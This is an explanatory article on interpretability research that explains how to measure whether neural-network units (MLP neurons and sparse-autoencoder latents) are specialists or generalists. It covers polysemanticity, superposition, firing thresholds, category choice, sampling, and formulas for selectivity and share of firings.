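# Specialist and generalist units in one neural network: measuring selectivity and share of firings

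## What specialist and generalist units are

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small components, called *units*, whose activity researchers can record individually. Some units become active for one kind of input, such as the ends of paragraphs, and others for many kinds. The difference matters to interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, because a unit with a single clear trigger is easy to label, and a network of labelled units would be much easier to explain.

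Most of this work concerns language models, which read text as a sequence of *tokens* (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). Every unit has an activity value on every token, often zero or close to it. A unit *fires* on a token when this value exceeds a threshold the researcher chooses. Vision models divide an image into patches, which play the same role as tokens.

### Neurons and latents

Nearly all current language models use the transformer design, which keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*, and lets every layer add to it. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token position separately. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write its main step as

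$$m_t = \phi(W_{\text{in}} h_t + b_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_t$ is the list of numbers that arrives at token $t$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{in}}$ are weights and offsets that come from training, and $\phi$ is a fixed curve that acts on each entry by itself. Each entry of $m_t$ is the activity of one *neuron*. Another table of weights converts these activities into an addition to the residual stream, so a neuron has an input side (the pattern that excites it) and an output side (what it contributes when active). GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers with 3,072 such neurons in each, or 36,864 in all.

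Neurons are more likely to be meaningful than an arbitrary set of coordinates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains that individual neurons matter to the computation because $\phi$ acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and get the same output. There is therefore some reason to expect training to align concepts with neurons, though it may not do so.

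A *latent* belongs to a separate model, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which researchers train afterwards on recordings of the network's activity. The SAE rewrites each recorded vector $x$, for instance the activities of one MLP layer on one token, as a few active entries from a much longer list. An encoder computes the entries,

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)_i$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$, which means that it adds up one fixed direction $d_i$ for each active entry, in proportion to that entry's strength. Training adjusts the weights to make $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$ small. The squared term penalises a bad copy, the sum penalises activity in the list, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Some newer variants drop the penalty and simply cap the number of active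 entries.

Each entry in the list is a latent. Many papers call the entries "features", a word also used for the concept an entry is supposed to represent. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, avoid this ambiguity by using "latent" for the entry itself. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion recorded vectors, and built lists of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Unlike neurons, latents are part of a description of the network, which runs without its SAE. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really consist of such parts or whether the parts are just a convenient way to describe them.

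### One unit, one concept

In the simplest picture of a neural network, every concept has its own unit. The usual example is the "grandmother neuron", which AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes as a neuron that responds only to grandmothers. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list the idea among the topics that AI research shares with neuroscience.

The picture combines two claims that Zhang and Wang (2026) separate in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, that each unit has one meaning and that each concept has one unit. Either can be true without the other. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small research language model, Zhang and Wang found a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same token only 7 times. Yet their directions $d_i$ were alike (a cosine similarity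 of 0.74, where 1 means identical), and adding either direction to the network's activity raised the score of one chosen test word by a similar amount. Judged by its firings alone, each latent seems to have one meaning, but their similar effects suggest that the two may be copies of one thing. Conversely, a network could have a single neuron for lipstick and use that same neuron for wild boars.

The claim that each concept has one unit looks doubtful for neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes concepts in dense models, where every neuron helps process every token, as typically spread across dozens of neurons. The evidence comes from *probes*, simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from the activity of $k$ neurons. In dense models, a probe on one neuron often does poorly, and its score improves as $k$ grows. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a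 few of many sub-networks, one neuron often does nearly as well as a larger group. A good score at $k = 1$ shows that one neuron is enough to detect the concept in the test data, but not whether another neuron would work equally well or what the chosen neuron fires on in other kinds of text.

Both claims also depend on what counts as a concept and how finely concepts are divided. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no human name. A neuron that responds to pictures of violins and of trumpets has one meaning if the list of concepts includes "musical instrument", and two if the list names individual instruments instead. Zhang and Wang treat "one meaning" as a claim relative to a list of concepts at a stated level of detail.

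### Breadth and meaning

Two easily confused pairs of terms describe a unit. *Specialist* and *generalist* describe the breadth of inputs it fires on. Selectivity measures how concentrated a unit's firings are in one category of input. A specialist has selectivity above a stated cut-off, while a generalist fires across many categories. *Monosemantic* and *polysemantic* describe whether a unit responds to one coherent concept or several unrelated ones. Once the categories are fixed, we can measure breadth by counting firings, but deciding whether a unit is monosemantic requires a judgement about what its firings have in common.

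A unit can fire on many different tokens and still have one meaning. Sun and colleagues found latents for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and track how far the current token is from the start of its sentence. "Position in the sentence" describes such a latent whatever the sentence is about. They point out that the model needs this information at every token to predict where the sentence will end. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examined the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and found even broader units, seven neurons that each fire on more than 75% of tokens. In Balogh's account, each monitors its own linguistic property. By contrast, Balogh identifies neuron 737, in the same layer, as a detector of paragraph boundaries. These labels are one researcher's interpretation of which classes of token activate each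 neuron, so their exact wording is open to some doubt.

By contrast, one neuron that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text, and no description much shorter than that list covers all four. Image classifiers have such neurons too, the best known being one that fires for cat faces and car fronts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more, from work by Dreyer and colleagues on the classifier ResNet50. One responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The number of meanings the second neuron has is debatable, since clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, though the birds are harder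 to group with them.

A polysemantic unit can be a specialist. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on roughly one token in ten thousand, and only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. These two meanings are unrelated, but if the categories are parts of speech, the latent counts as a specialist because all its firings are on proper nouns.

Conversely, a unit can seem to have several meanings when it has one simple trigger. The word "bank" occurs in texts about rivers and in texts about money, so a neuron that detects the written word will fire in both. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested for this in GPT-2, starting with neurons that respond to particular word forms. By its measure, 67.3% of them did not distinguish between a word's senses, and only 0.1% were selective for one sense. Classifiers using the neurons that did not distinguish senses identified the word form 85%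 of the time and the sense 42% of the time, which is close to chance. The paper concludes that most neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic are detectors of word forms.

Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling a neuron polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activity also alters the model's behaviour in ways that involve both. Most of the examples above are based on what makes a unit fire, so showing that they meet this definition would require an experiment that changes the unit's activity.

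### Polysemanticity and superposition

*Superposition* is a hypothesis about why people observe polysemanticity when they look at what makes a neuron fire. On this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction (a particular mixture of many neurons) and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes problems when the concepts involved occur together. This is rare because most concepts are absent from most tokens, and the network can usually recover which concepts are present from the combined activity.

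If a layer holds more concepts than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several concepts. But finding such neurons does not show that concepts outnumber neurons. Barez and colleagues state that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite Lecomte and colleagues, who obtained polysemantic neurons in a setting where the concepts did not outnumber the neurons. A successful SAE does not prove superposition either, because the method can recover interpretable latents where no superposition exists.

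Bricken and colleagues tried to eliminate polysemantic neurons by training models in which very few neurons are active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explained why with a small example. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the next token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two features. This differs from superposition, where features have separate directions that a later step could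 tell apart, because the neuron's output is identical for A and B.

Other causes are possible. A network might have few enough concepts to give each a perpendicular direction, but these directions might not line up with individual neurons. It might encode concepts nonlinearly, so that no set of directions captures them. Or it might memorise inputs in something like a lookup table, with no concept-like parts. The remedy depends on the cause. Rotating the coordinates would be enough to separate perpendicular concepts, but superposition requires more directions than there are neurons, which an SAE provides.

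### Counting units and counting firings

Whether specialists or generalists predominate in a network can depend on whether we count units or firings. Neurons that fire only on a paragraph break or a rare name contribute few firings each, so a single neuron that fires on three of every four tokens outweighs a great many of them in a count of firings. Most units can therefore be specialists while most firings come from generalists. Similarly, most entries in an English dictionary are rare words, even though most of the words on a page are common ones.

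Use is this uneven in SAEs. Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 of them, each with thousands of latents and often tens of thousands. In the median case, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activity on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. These figures measure strength of activity, which is related to the number of firings but not the same. Zhang and Wang object that existing evaluations mostly average over latents with equal weight, so a latent that hardly ever fires affects the score as much as one that is active almost everywhere.

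Both counts are correct, but they suit different purposes. If a network has many narrow units and a few very busy broad ones, a researcher who draws units at random will get specialists nearly every time, and could reasonably conclude that the network is a collection of narrow detectors. A researcher who instead picks a token at random and lists the units active on it may find mostly generalists.

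## Deciding what counts as a firing and as a category

To count firings, researchers need a rule for when a unit is on. To sort units into specialists and generalists, they also need a list of categories. They choose both before scoring units, and changing either can reclassify a specialist as a generalist even if the network stays the same.

### Thresholds

The obvious threshold for latents is zero, since an SAE sets every inactive latent to exactly zero. Neurons in current language models have no such off state, because these models replace ReLU with smooth functions that hardly ever output exactly zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, plotted the values of a neuron in Google's Gemma 3 4B and found a sharp peak at zero with long tails on both sides. A threshold of zero would split this peak and count many negligible values as firings.

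A firing threshold of zero can also be too low for latents. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) reports that 5,768 latents of an image SAE were active on at least one of 5,000 cat pictures. A few fired on all 5,000, but most fired on only a few pictures, and only a small subset were strongly active on average.

The researcher has to pick a cut-off above zero for neurons, and a single cut-off rarely suits every layer. In Qwen 3, a family of models from Alibaba, the numbers in the residual stream get larger in late layers, and so does neuron activity. The cut-off that keeps a given number of neurons is about ten times higher in late layers than in early ones. A single cut-off would therefore give late layers a large share of firings just because their activity is larger. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead keep the $k$ neurons with the largest absolute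 activity in each layer on each token, where $k$ is 32, 64 or 128. This makes shares easy to calculate, because each layer has exactly $k$ firings per token and a neuron's share of them is its firing rate divided by $k$. If $k = 64$, a neuron that fires on 32% of tokens has 0.5% of the layer's firings. The drawback is that whether a neuron fires now depends on how active the other neurons in its layer are.

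Percentiles are less suitable as cut-offs for firing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in a Qwen model have most of their influence when their activity is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But applying these cut-offs to each neuron separately would count every neuron as firing on 6% of tokens, so all firing shares would be equal.

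### Poles and gates

Most recent models use *gated* neurons, which have two sets of input weights. In the common SwiGLU version, a neuron's activity on an input $x$ is

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Swish is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28. The first factor works as a gate. When it is near zero, the neuron is nearly off, and when it is large, the sign of the second factor determines whether the activity is positive or negative. These two signs are the neuron's *poles*. A negative firing affects the model as much as a positive one of the same size, because it adds the same output direction with the sign reversed.

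A neuron's positive and negative poles can respond to unrelated text. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a neuron whose top positive values, about 2.8, come from code with comparison and minus operators and from formal text about positive and negative signs. Its most negative example, at −4.53, is a sentence about something that did not happen until 1817. A researcher who counted only positive values would call this neuron a specialist in polarity and miss its strongest firing. One who used absolute values would find two unrelated triggers. Counting each pole as a separate unit would give two apparent specialists.

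Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating the poles separately, based on the activation formula. Write $g$ for $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u$ for $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$. When $g$ is large and positive, $\text{Swish}(g) \approx g$, so $a \approx gu$. If $g$ and $u$ are also similar in magnitude, the firing strengthens fastest when $x$ moves along $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{in}}$ at the positive pole and along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{in}}$ at the negative pole. These directions are nearly perpendicular if the two weight vectors have similar lengths, so each pole effectively detects something different. Strong firings were about equally common at both poles.

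*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) defines a neuron's activation as the gate factor alone rather than the full product. Under that definition, the polarity text and the "until" sentence would both give positive values, so the two poles would no longer be distinguished.

A nearly closed gate can matter too, because Swish dips below zero, so a negative gate and a negative second factor multiply to give a small positive activity. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and sorted each neuron's activity by the signs of the two factors. They examined one neuron in the last layer whose output direction corresponds to the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens it had a positive gate and a negative second factor, and its strongest values with these signs usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile"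 and "instead". Both factors were negative on only 17.34% of tokens, but the largest values in this group came where "again" was a plausible next word, for example on "once". These values never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's full range was −5.12 to 3.48. A high threshold would therefore have removed the firings that were easiest to interpret.

### Weak firings

That neuron is probably an exception, since strong firings are usually easier to explain than weak ones. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) give an example of a latent from a *transcoder* for the language model SmolLM2-135M. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. They divided the latent's firings by strength into deciles. In the top seven deciles, the latent seems to fire inside docstrings, the explanatory text that programmers put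 in Python code. In the bottom three, it fires in a wider range of text unrelated to code.

If each decile holds the same number of firings and the categories are code and everything else, about 70% of this latent's firings are on code when we count every non-zero value. If we drop the weakest three deciles, the figure is close to 100%. With a selectivity cut-off of 90%, for example, the latent would count as a generalist under the first threshold and a specialist under the second.

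This is one latent, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern in the neurons of Gemma 3 4B. They tested how easy it was to tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the examples came from the top of each unit's range, and noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Counting weak firings therefore makes units look more general, and it seems to affect neurons more than latents, so a comparison that counts every non-zero value will be biased against neurons.

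There is some evidence that weak firings are not just noise. Quirke and colleagues trained transcoders whose latents could only be 0 or 1, which rules out weak firings. The average latent became easier to explain, but more latents fired extremely often, one of them on over half of all tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret. When Quirke and colleagues weighted latents by how often they fired, the ordinary transcoders were slightly easier to explain. They suspect that the very frequent latents had taken on the information that weak firings carry in ordinary transcoders. Testing whether weak firings matter to the model's output requires separate experiments that delete them. The safest way to count firings is to repeat the count at several thresholds and see which units change groups.

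### Categories

Suppose a unit fires 1,000 times on a set of animal photographs, 500 times on cats and 500 times on dogs. If the categories are mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, all its firings are in one category and it is a specialist. If the categories are species, it is a generalist under any cut-off above 50%. Merging categories can raise the share of firings in the category where a unit fires most, but never lower it, and splitting has the opposite effect. A researcher can therefore get almost any proportion of specialists by choosing broader or narrower categories.

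Dravid and colleagues used single neurons to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several programming languages. One neuron from Pythia-6.9B recovered almost the entire JavaScript subset, with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect). Another neuron that was active on JavaScript text scored only 0.09, against 0.06 for random selection, and appears to respond to web code more broadly. Elsewhere in the same work, they divide text into code, mathematics, formal or scientific writing, general prose and conversation. Under those categories, both neurons could be code specialists, but if the categories are programming languages, only the first is a specialist.

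The categories can come from people, from a clustering algorithm or from a language model. Handmade labels are easy to count and compare between networks, but they may not include the right category. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines someone studying a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Without the concept of entropy, that person would conclude that the quantity was polysemantic. Some evidence also suggests that human categories fit SAEs imperfectly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared the sets of latents that different concepts activate, and found that similarity between these sets matched human category boundaries no better than the model's original activity did. Adding an adjective to a noun could switch off many of the latents that the noun had activated.

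Clustering avoids the need for a list. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into purer parts by identifying the circuits (groups of connected units) relevant to it. But somebody still has to decide how many groups to make or how similar their members must be, so the problem of the cats and dogs remains. Clustering also risks circularity, because groups that come from a network's own activity are likely to suit its units.

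Language models can label thousands of units, but the labels may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Quirke and colleagues had Llama 3.1 describe each latent from 40 examples and then use the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. One description, the verb "search" and its variants, got a perfect score even though the latent had stayed off on several occurrences of such words. This didn't lower the score because the non-firing passages in the test were chosen at random and so rarely mentioned searching. Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most strongly activated a vision neuron showed one coherent feature, which leaves out the weak firings.

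Hand-made categories at two or more levels of detail seem the best option for measuring firing shares, despite their gaps. They don't depend on the units being scored, and a reader can see how much the result changes between levels.

### The sample

A unit that fires on both song titles and dates will look like a specialist if the sample contains many song titles but no dates. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this happens with real text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, a language model from Google, on four collections of sentences and read the ten sentences that activated each unit most. On questions from the website Quora, unit 221 appeared to respond to song titles. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. On novels, its top sentences included some about people taking things out of a pocket or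 briefcase. Across the four collections, the units they examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

These units were coordinates of BERT's final summary of a sentence, not MLP neurons, and there is less reason to expect such coordinates to have meanings of their own. Random directions through the same space gave patterns about as often as single units did (82% and 80%, against 14% for random sets of sentences). The study is therefore weak evidence about how many meanings an MLP neuron has, but much better evidence that a clear pattern in one dataset can be misleading. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy, which suggests that each dataset covers only its own part of the language.

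Latents can have the same problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied why classifiers built on SAE latents did poorly when the data changed, and traced one failure to a single latent that did not carry over. By contrast, *CytoSAE* (2025) found that the concepts in an SAE for images of blood cells looked consistent across four datasets, although this was a visual comparison within a narrow subject. Using a mixed sample helps, and *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixture of text sources, but acknowledged that the illusion could still occur.

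The balance of categories in a sample matters as well as their variety. If 80% of a sample is code, a unit that fires at random will have about 80% of its firings on code. Dravid and colleagues correct for this by dividing a category's share of the top examples by its share of all tokens, so that 1 means no preference. If the same correction were applied to firings, a unit with 40% of its firings on code in a sample that is 10% code would score 4. Corrections of this kind can't make up for a category that is missing from the sample.

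Units that fire rarely also need a large sample. For one latent in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, the listed sample was 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire about three times in that sample. Three firings in the same category may look like perfect selectivity, but they could easily be a coincidence.

### What to state with a firing share

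Some studies also exclude units from the start. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates chosen latents, discarded those that fired on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%. This suits its purpose, but in a count of firing shares it would remove the generalists that fire most often and the specialists that fire least. *ContextBench* also defines low and high density relative to the size of the SAE, so a latent that fires on 0.07% of tokens has low density in one of its two SAE collections and high density in the other.

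No standard prescribes what a report of firing shares should contain, but these choices suggest a minimum:

- The model and layers, the type of unit and, for gated neurons, the formula for activity and whether the two poles count separately.
- The threshold rule, its value in each layer, and the results at one stricter and one looser setting.
- The set of units whose firings make up the total (one layer or the whole model), any units left out, and the fraction of firings they had.
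- The dataset, the number of tokens, the length of each passage, and whether markers such as the one that opens a text are part of the count. Quirke and colleagues, for example, exclude it.
- The categories at each level of detail, the share of tokens in each, who or what assigned the labels, and whether they did so before looking at the firings.

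## Scoring selectivity and share of firings

Once a researcher has chosen a threshold and a list of categories, scoring is mostly arithmetic. The two formulas below are not an established measure, because no standard index combines selectivity with share of firings.

### The two formulas

Let $n(i,c)$ be the number of times unit $i$ fires on tokens of category $c$, and let $T_c$ be the number of tokens in that category. Dividing one by the other gives the unit's firing rate within the category, $p(i,c) = n(i,c)/T_c$. The unit's selectivity is its highest rate as a fraction of the sum of its rates:

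$$S_i = \frac{\max_c\, p(i,c)}{\sum_c p(i,c)}$$

The category with the highest rate is the unit's *home category*. If all categories have the same number of tokens, $S_i$ is the fraction of the unit's firings that fall in its home category.

Using rates instead of raw counts corrects for category size. With four categories, a unit that fires on 45% of the tokens in each category has a selectivity of 0.25, the lowest possible value, even if most of the sample is code.

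That minimum is $1/K$ for $K$ categories, so scores from studies with different numbers of categories aren't directly comparable. A selectivity of 0.25 means no preference among four categories, but a clear preference among twenty. Very small categories can also make scores unreliable, because a single stray firing in a category of 20 tokens gives a rate of 0.05, higher than the 0.04 from 40 firings in a category of 1,000.

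The firing share of unit $i$ is its total divided by the total for all units:

$$F_i = \frac{\sum_c n(i,c)}{\sum_j \sum_c n(j,c)}$$

The share of a group is the sum of its members' shares. This formula does not correct for category size because it describes how active the units are on the actual sample. Replacing $n$ with $p$ would give the share in an imaginary sample with equal amounts of every category. The two versions differ most when the specialists' home categories are rare in the sample.

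### An invented example with ten units

In a hypothetical example, a layer of ten units processes four categories of 1,000 tokens each. Eight of the units fire 50 times each, including 45 times in the unit's own home category. The other two fire 1,800 times each, spread evenly over the four categories.

| | Eight specialists | Two generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Firings per unit | 50 | 1,800 |
| Firings per unit in any one home category | 45 | 450 |
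| Selectivity | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Share of units | 80% | 20% |
| Total firings | 400 | 3,600 |
| Share of firings | 10% | 90% |

Any cut-off between 0.25 and 0.90 puts the same units in each group. Real networks are unlikely to have such a wide gap in scores, and units with intermediate scores will change groups as the cut-off moves.

The average selectivity of this layer depends on what we average over. If every unit counts equally, it is $(8 \times 0.90 + 2 \times 0.25)/10 = 0.77$. If every firing counts equally, each unit's selectivity has a weight equal to its firing share, and the average is $0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.25 = 0.315$. The second figure also has a direct meaning when the categories are equal in size: 31.5% of all firings occur in the home category of the unit that fires. (The generalists are equally active in all four categories, so any one of them can serve as home.)

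Comparing the two averages shows whether selectivity and firing rate are related, which neither average can show alone. If ten units all had a selectivity of 0.77, both averages would be 0.77. The per-firing average is lower than the per-unit average only if the units that fire most tend to be less selective, and it is higher if they tend to be more selective.

### Taking strength into account

Both averages give a barely active unit the same weight as a very active one. Suppose specialists always fire at strength 5 and generalists at strength 1. The sum of squared activity is then $400 \times 25 = 10{,}000$ for the specialists and $3{,}600 \times 1 = 3{,}600$ for the generalists, so the specialists account for about 74% of the total. The sum of plain activity is 2,000 for the specialists and 3,600 for the generalists, which lowers the specialists' share to about 36%.

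The same ten units can therefore look mostly specialist or mostly generalist, and each weighting suits a different question:

- **Each unit counts equally.** This suits someone who wants to label every unit and needs to know how many will have a narrow trigger.
- **Each firing counts equally.** This suits someone who reads through a passage and tries to explain it from the units that are on. In the example, the average token has 0.9 generalists and 0.1 specialists active.
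- **Each firing counts by its squared strength.** This describes which units account for the size of the layer's activity. It suits someone who wants to know what a good copy of that activity would have to include.

The third weighting has a geometric justification for SAE latents. If the directions that an SAE adds together were perpendicular and all had length 1, the squared length of their weighted sum would equal the sum of the squared strengths, and a latent's share of squared activity would be its share of the squared length. Real directions overlap, so this is only approximate. It can be inaccurate for neurons because their output weights differ in length, so a weakly active neuron with large output weights may add more to the residual stream than a strongly active one with small weights.

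Squaring also makes the result sensitive to a few extreme values. One firing at strength 50 counts as much as 2,500 firings at strength 1. In the example, specialists would account for half the squared activity if they fired three times as strongly as generalists, but they would have to fire nine times as strongly to account for half the plain sum. Units with a large share of activity, however we calculate it, may still have little effect on the model's predictions.

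### Entropy across languages

The closest published relative of $S_i$ comes from work on multilingual models. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, to find neurons tied to particular languages. They calculate a neuron's firing rate in each language and divide the rates by their sum, which gives a profile $q(c)$ that adds up to 1. LAPE is the entropy of that profile:

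$$\text{LAPE}_i = -\sum_c q(c) \ln q(c)$$

Low LAPE values mean that a few languages dominate. $S_i$ is the largest entry of the same profile, so the two measures usually agree, but LAPE also depends on how the rest of the profile is distributed. For example, one neuron might fire equally often in two of four languages and never in the others, while another has half its profile in one language and the rest spread evenly over the other three. Both have a selectivity of 0.5, but the first has an entropy of 0.69 and the second 1.24. LAPE is the better choice for Tang and colleagues, who wanted neurons that prefer one or two languages, while $S_i$ is easier to read as a proportion.

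Like selectivity, LAPE depends on the list of categories, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) points out. It also depends on the threshold for counting a firing. Tang and colleagues and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) both count any activity above zero, which is a permissive rule for models whose neurons are rarely at exactly zero.

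Entropy doesn't measure how often a neuron fires, so a neuron that fires only in Finnish gets the same perfect score whether it fires three times or 30,000. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a neuron's firing rate in a language to exceed a minimum. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a stricter version to models that handle both images and text. It divides a neuron's firings for each culture by the number of tokens for that culture, the same correction as in $p(i,c)$, and keeps only neurons whose highest rate is above the 95th percentile of all such rates. A 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, which *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses as a baseline, also selects neurons partly by their highest rate.

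These methods combine selectivity and firing rate, but they use the rate to choose neurons and don't calculate each group's share of firings. They also can't measure how common specialists are if the researcher sets the number in advance. For example, the study of culture-sensitive neurons selects the top 1% of neurons under every method to compare the methods fairly. It would select the same number in a network with hardly any specialists as in one with many.

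*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* uses no firing threshold. It compares the whole range of a neuron's values between groups of languages, and accepts the neuron only if the distributions overlap by no more than a set amount. It then separates neurons tied to one language from neurons tied to several. This avoids having to decide when a neuron is on, but it also means that a share of firings can't be calculated.

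### The ratio $r$ in toy models

Other measures of selectivity come from artificial settings in which the researcher knows the right categories. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on inputs made from 512 features of their own design. In the standard setting, each feature was present in about one input in 64, so that a typical input contained eight, and the network received only 64 numbers from which to recover them. To score a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time at strength 1 and recorded the neuron's response. With $a_{ij}$ for the response of neuron $i$ to feature $j$ alone, the score is

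$$r_i = \frac{\max_j a_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,a_{ij}>0} a_{ij} + 10^{-10}}$$

where the tiny constant prevents division by zero for neurons that never respond. The numerator is the strongest response, and the denominator is the sum of all positive responses. A neuron that responds to a single feature has $r = 1$, and one that responds equally to ten features has $r = 0.1$. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if $r$ was above 0.999. They describe the exact cut-off as arbitrary, but it let them track how the number of such neurons changed with the training set-up.

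The ratio does not depend on how often each feature occurs. A neuron that responds at strength 1 to one feature and 0.1 to another has $r \approx 0.91$. If the second feature is a hundred times as common and the firing threshold is below 0.1, about 99% of the neuron's firings are weak responses to the second feature. The correction for category size in $S_i$ also removes the effect of frequency, but firing share measures that effect separately, and no similar measure accompanies $r$.

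Testing features one at a time also misses neurons that respond to combinations. A neuron that fires only when two particular features occur together would never fire in these tests and would score zero, even though it has a precise trigger. The more basic limitation is that nobody has a complete list of the features of ordinary text, so $r$ cannot be calculated in this form for a language model.

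### The monosemanticity score $M$

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) also uses artificial data, but its categories are clusters of inputs instead of single features. The data in the first experiment had 25 clusters, each centred on its own mean $\mu_c$. A network with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons had to predict a number from each input. Within a cluster, that number depended on the input's position along one direction, $v_c$, which differed between clusters. The network therefore had to identify both the input's cluster and the direction that mattered there, without any cluster labels.

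They assign a neuron to a cluster by looking at its input weights, before considering its activity. If the angle between the weight vector and the plane through $\mu_c$ and $v_c$ has a cosine of at least 0.9, they call the neuron specialised to cluster $c$. For gated neurons, both sets of input weights have to pass. The monosemanticity score then measures how much of the neuron's activity that cluster accounts for:

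$$M_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j(X)^2 \mid C = c]}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[h_j(X)^2 \mid C = k]}$$

The numerator is the neuron's average squared activity on inputs from its own cluster, and the denominator is the sum of the same average over all clusters. Because each term is an average within one cluster, larger clusters don't count for more. With $K$ clusters, a neuron that is equally active on all of them scores $1/K$, or 0.04 when $K = 25$.

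$M$ resembles $S_i$ but uses squared strength instead of firings, so weak stray firings count for much less. Suppose a specialist in the ten-unit example fires at strength 5 in its home category and at strength 1 elsewhere. Its selectivity is still 0.90, but its share of squared activity at home is $1{,}125/1{,}130$, or more than 0.99. Similarly, a latent like the one that fired strongly inside docstrings and weakly on unrelated text would look more selective under $M$ than under a count of every non-zero value.

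A unit that fires only a few times will have a highest category by luck, which inflates $S_i$. $M$ avoids this because it fixes the home cluster from the weights instead of taking the maximum. It can fall below $1/K$, even to zero, if the unit is active mainly on clusters other than its home cluster.

This measure gives no score to neurons whose weights match no cluster. With the common ReLU activation function, only about 16% of active neurons in the first experiment passed the weight test, so the average $M$ covers only a minority of active neurons and leaves out most of those that might be generalists. Abedsoltan and colleagues also depart from the usual terms, using "specialised" for a property of the weights and "monosemantic" for activity concentrated in one cluster. "Monosemantic" is closer to what "specialist" means here. As with $r$, the researcher has to know the categories in advance,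 and the average counts every specialised neuron equally, however much it fires.

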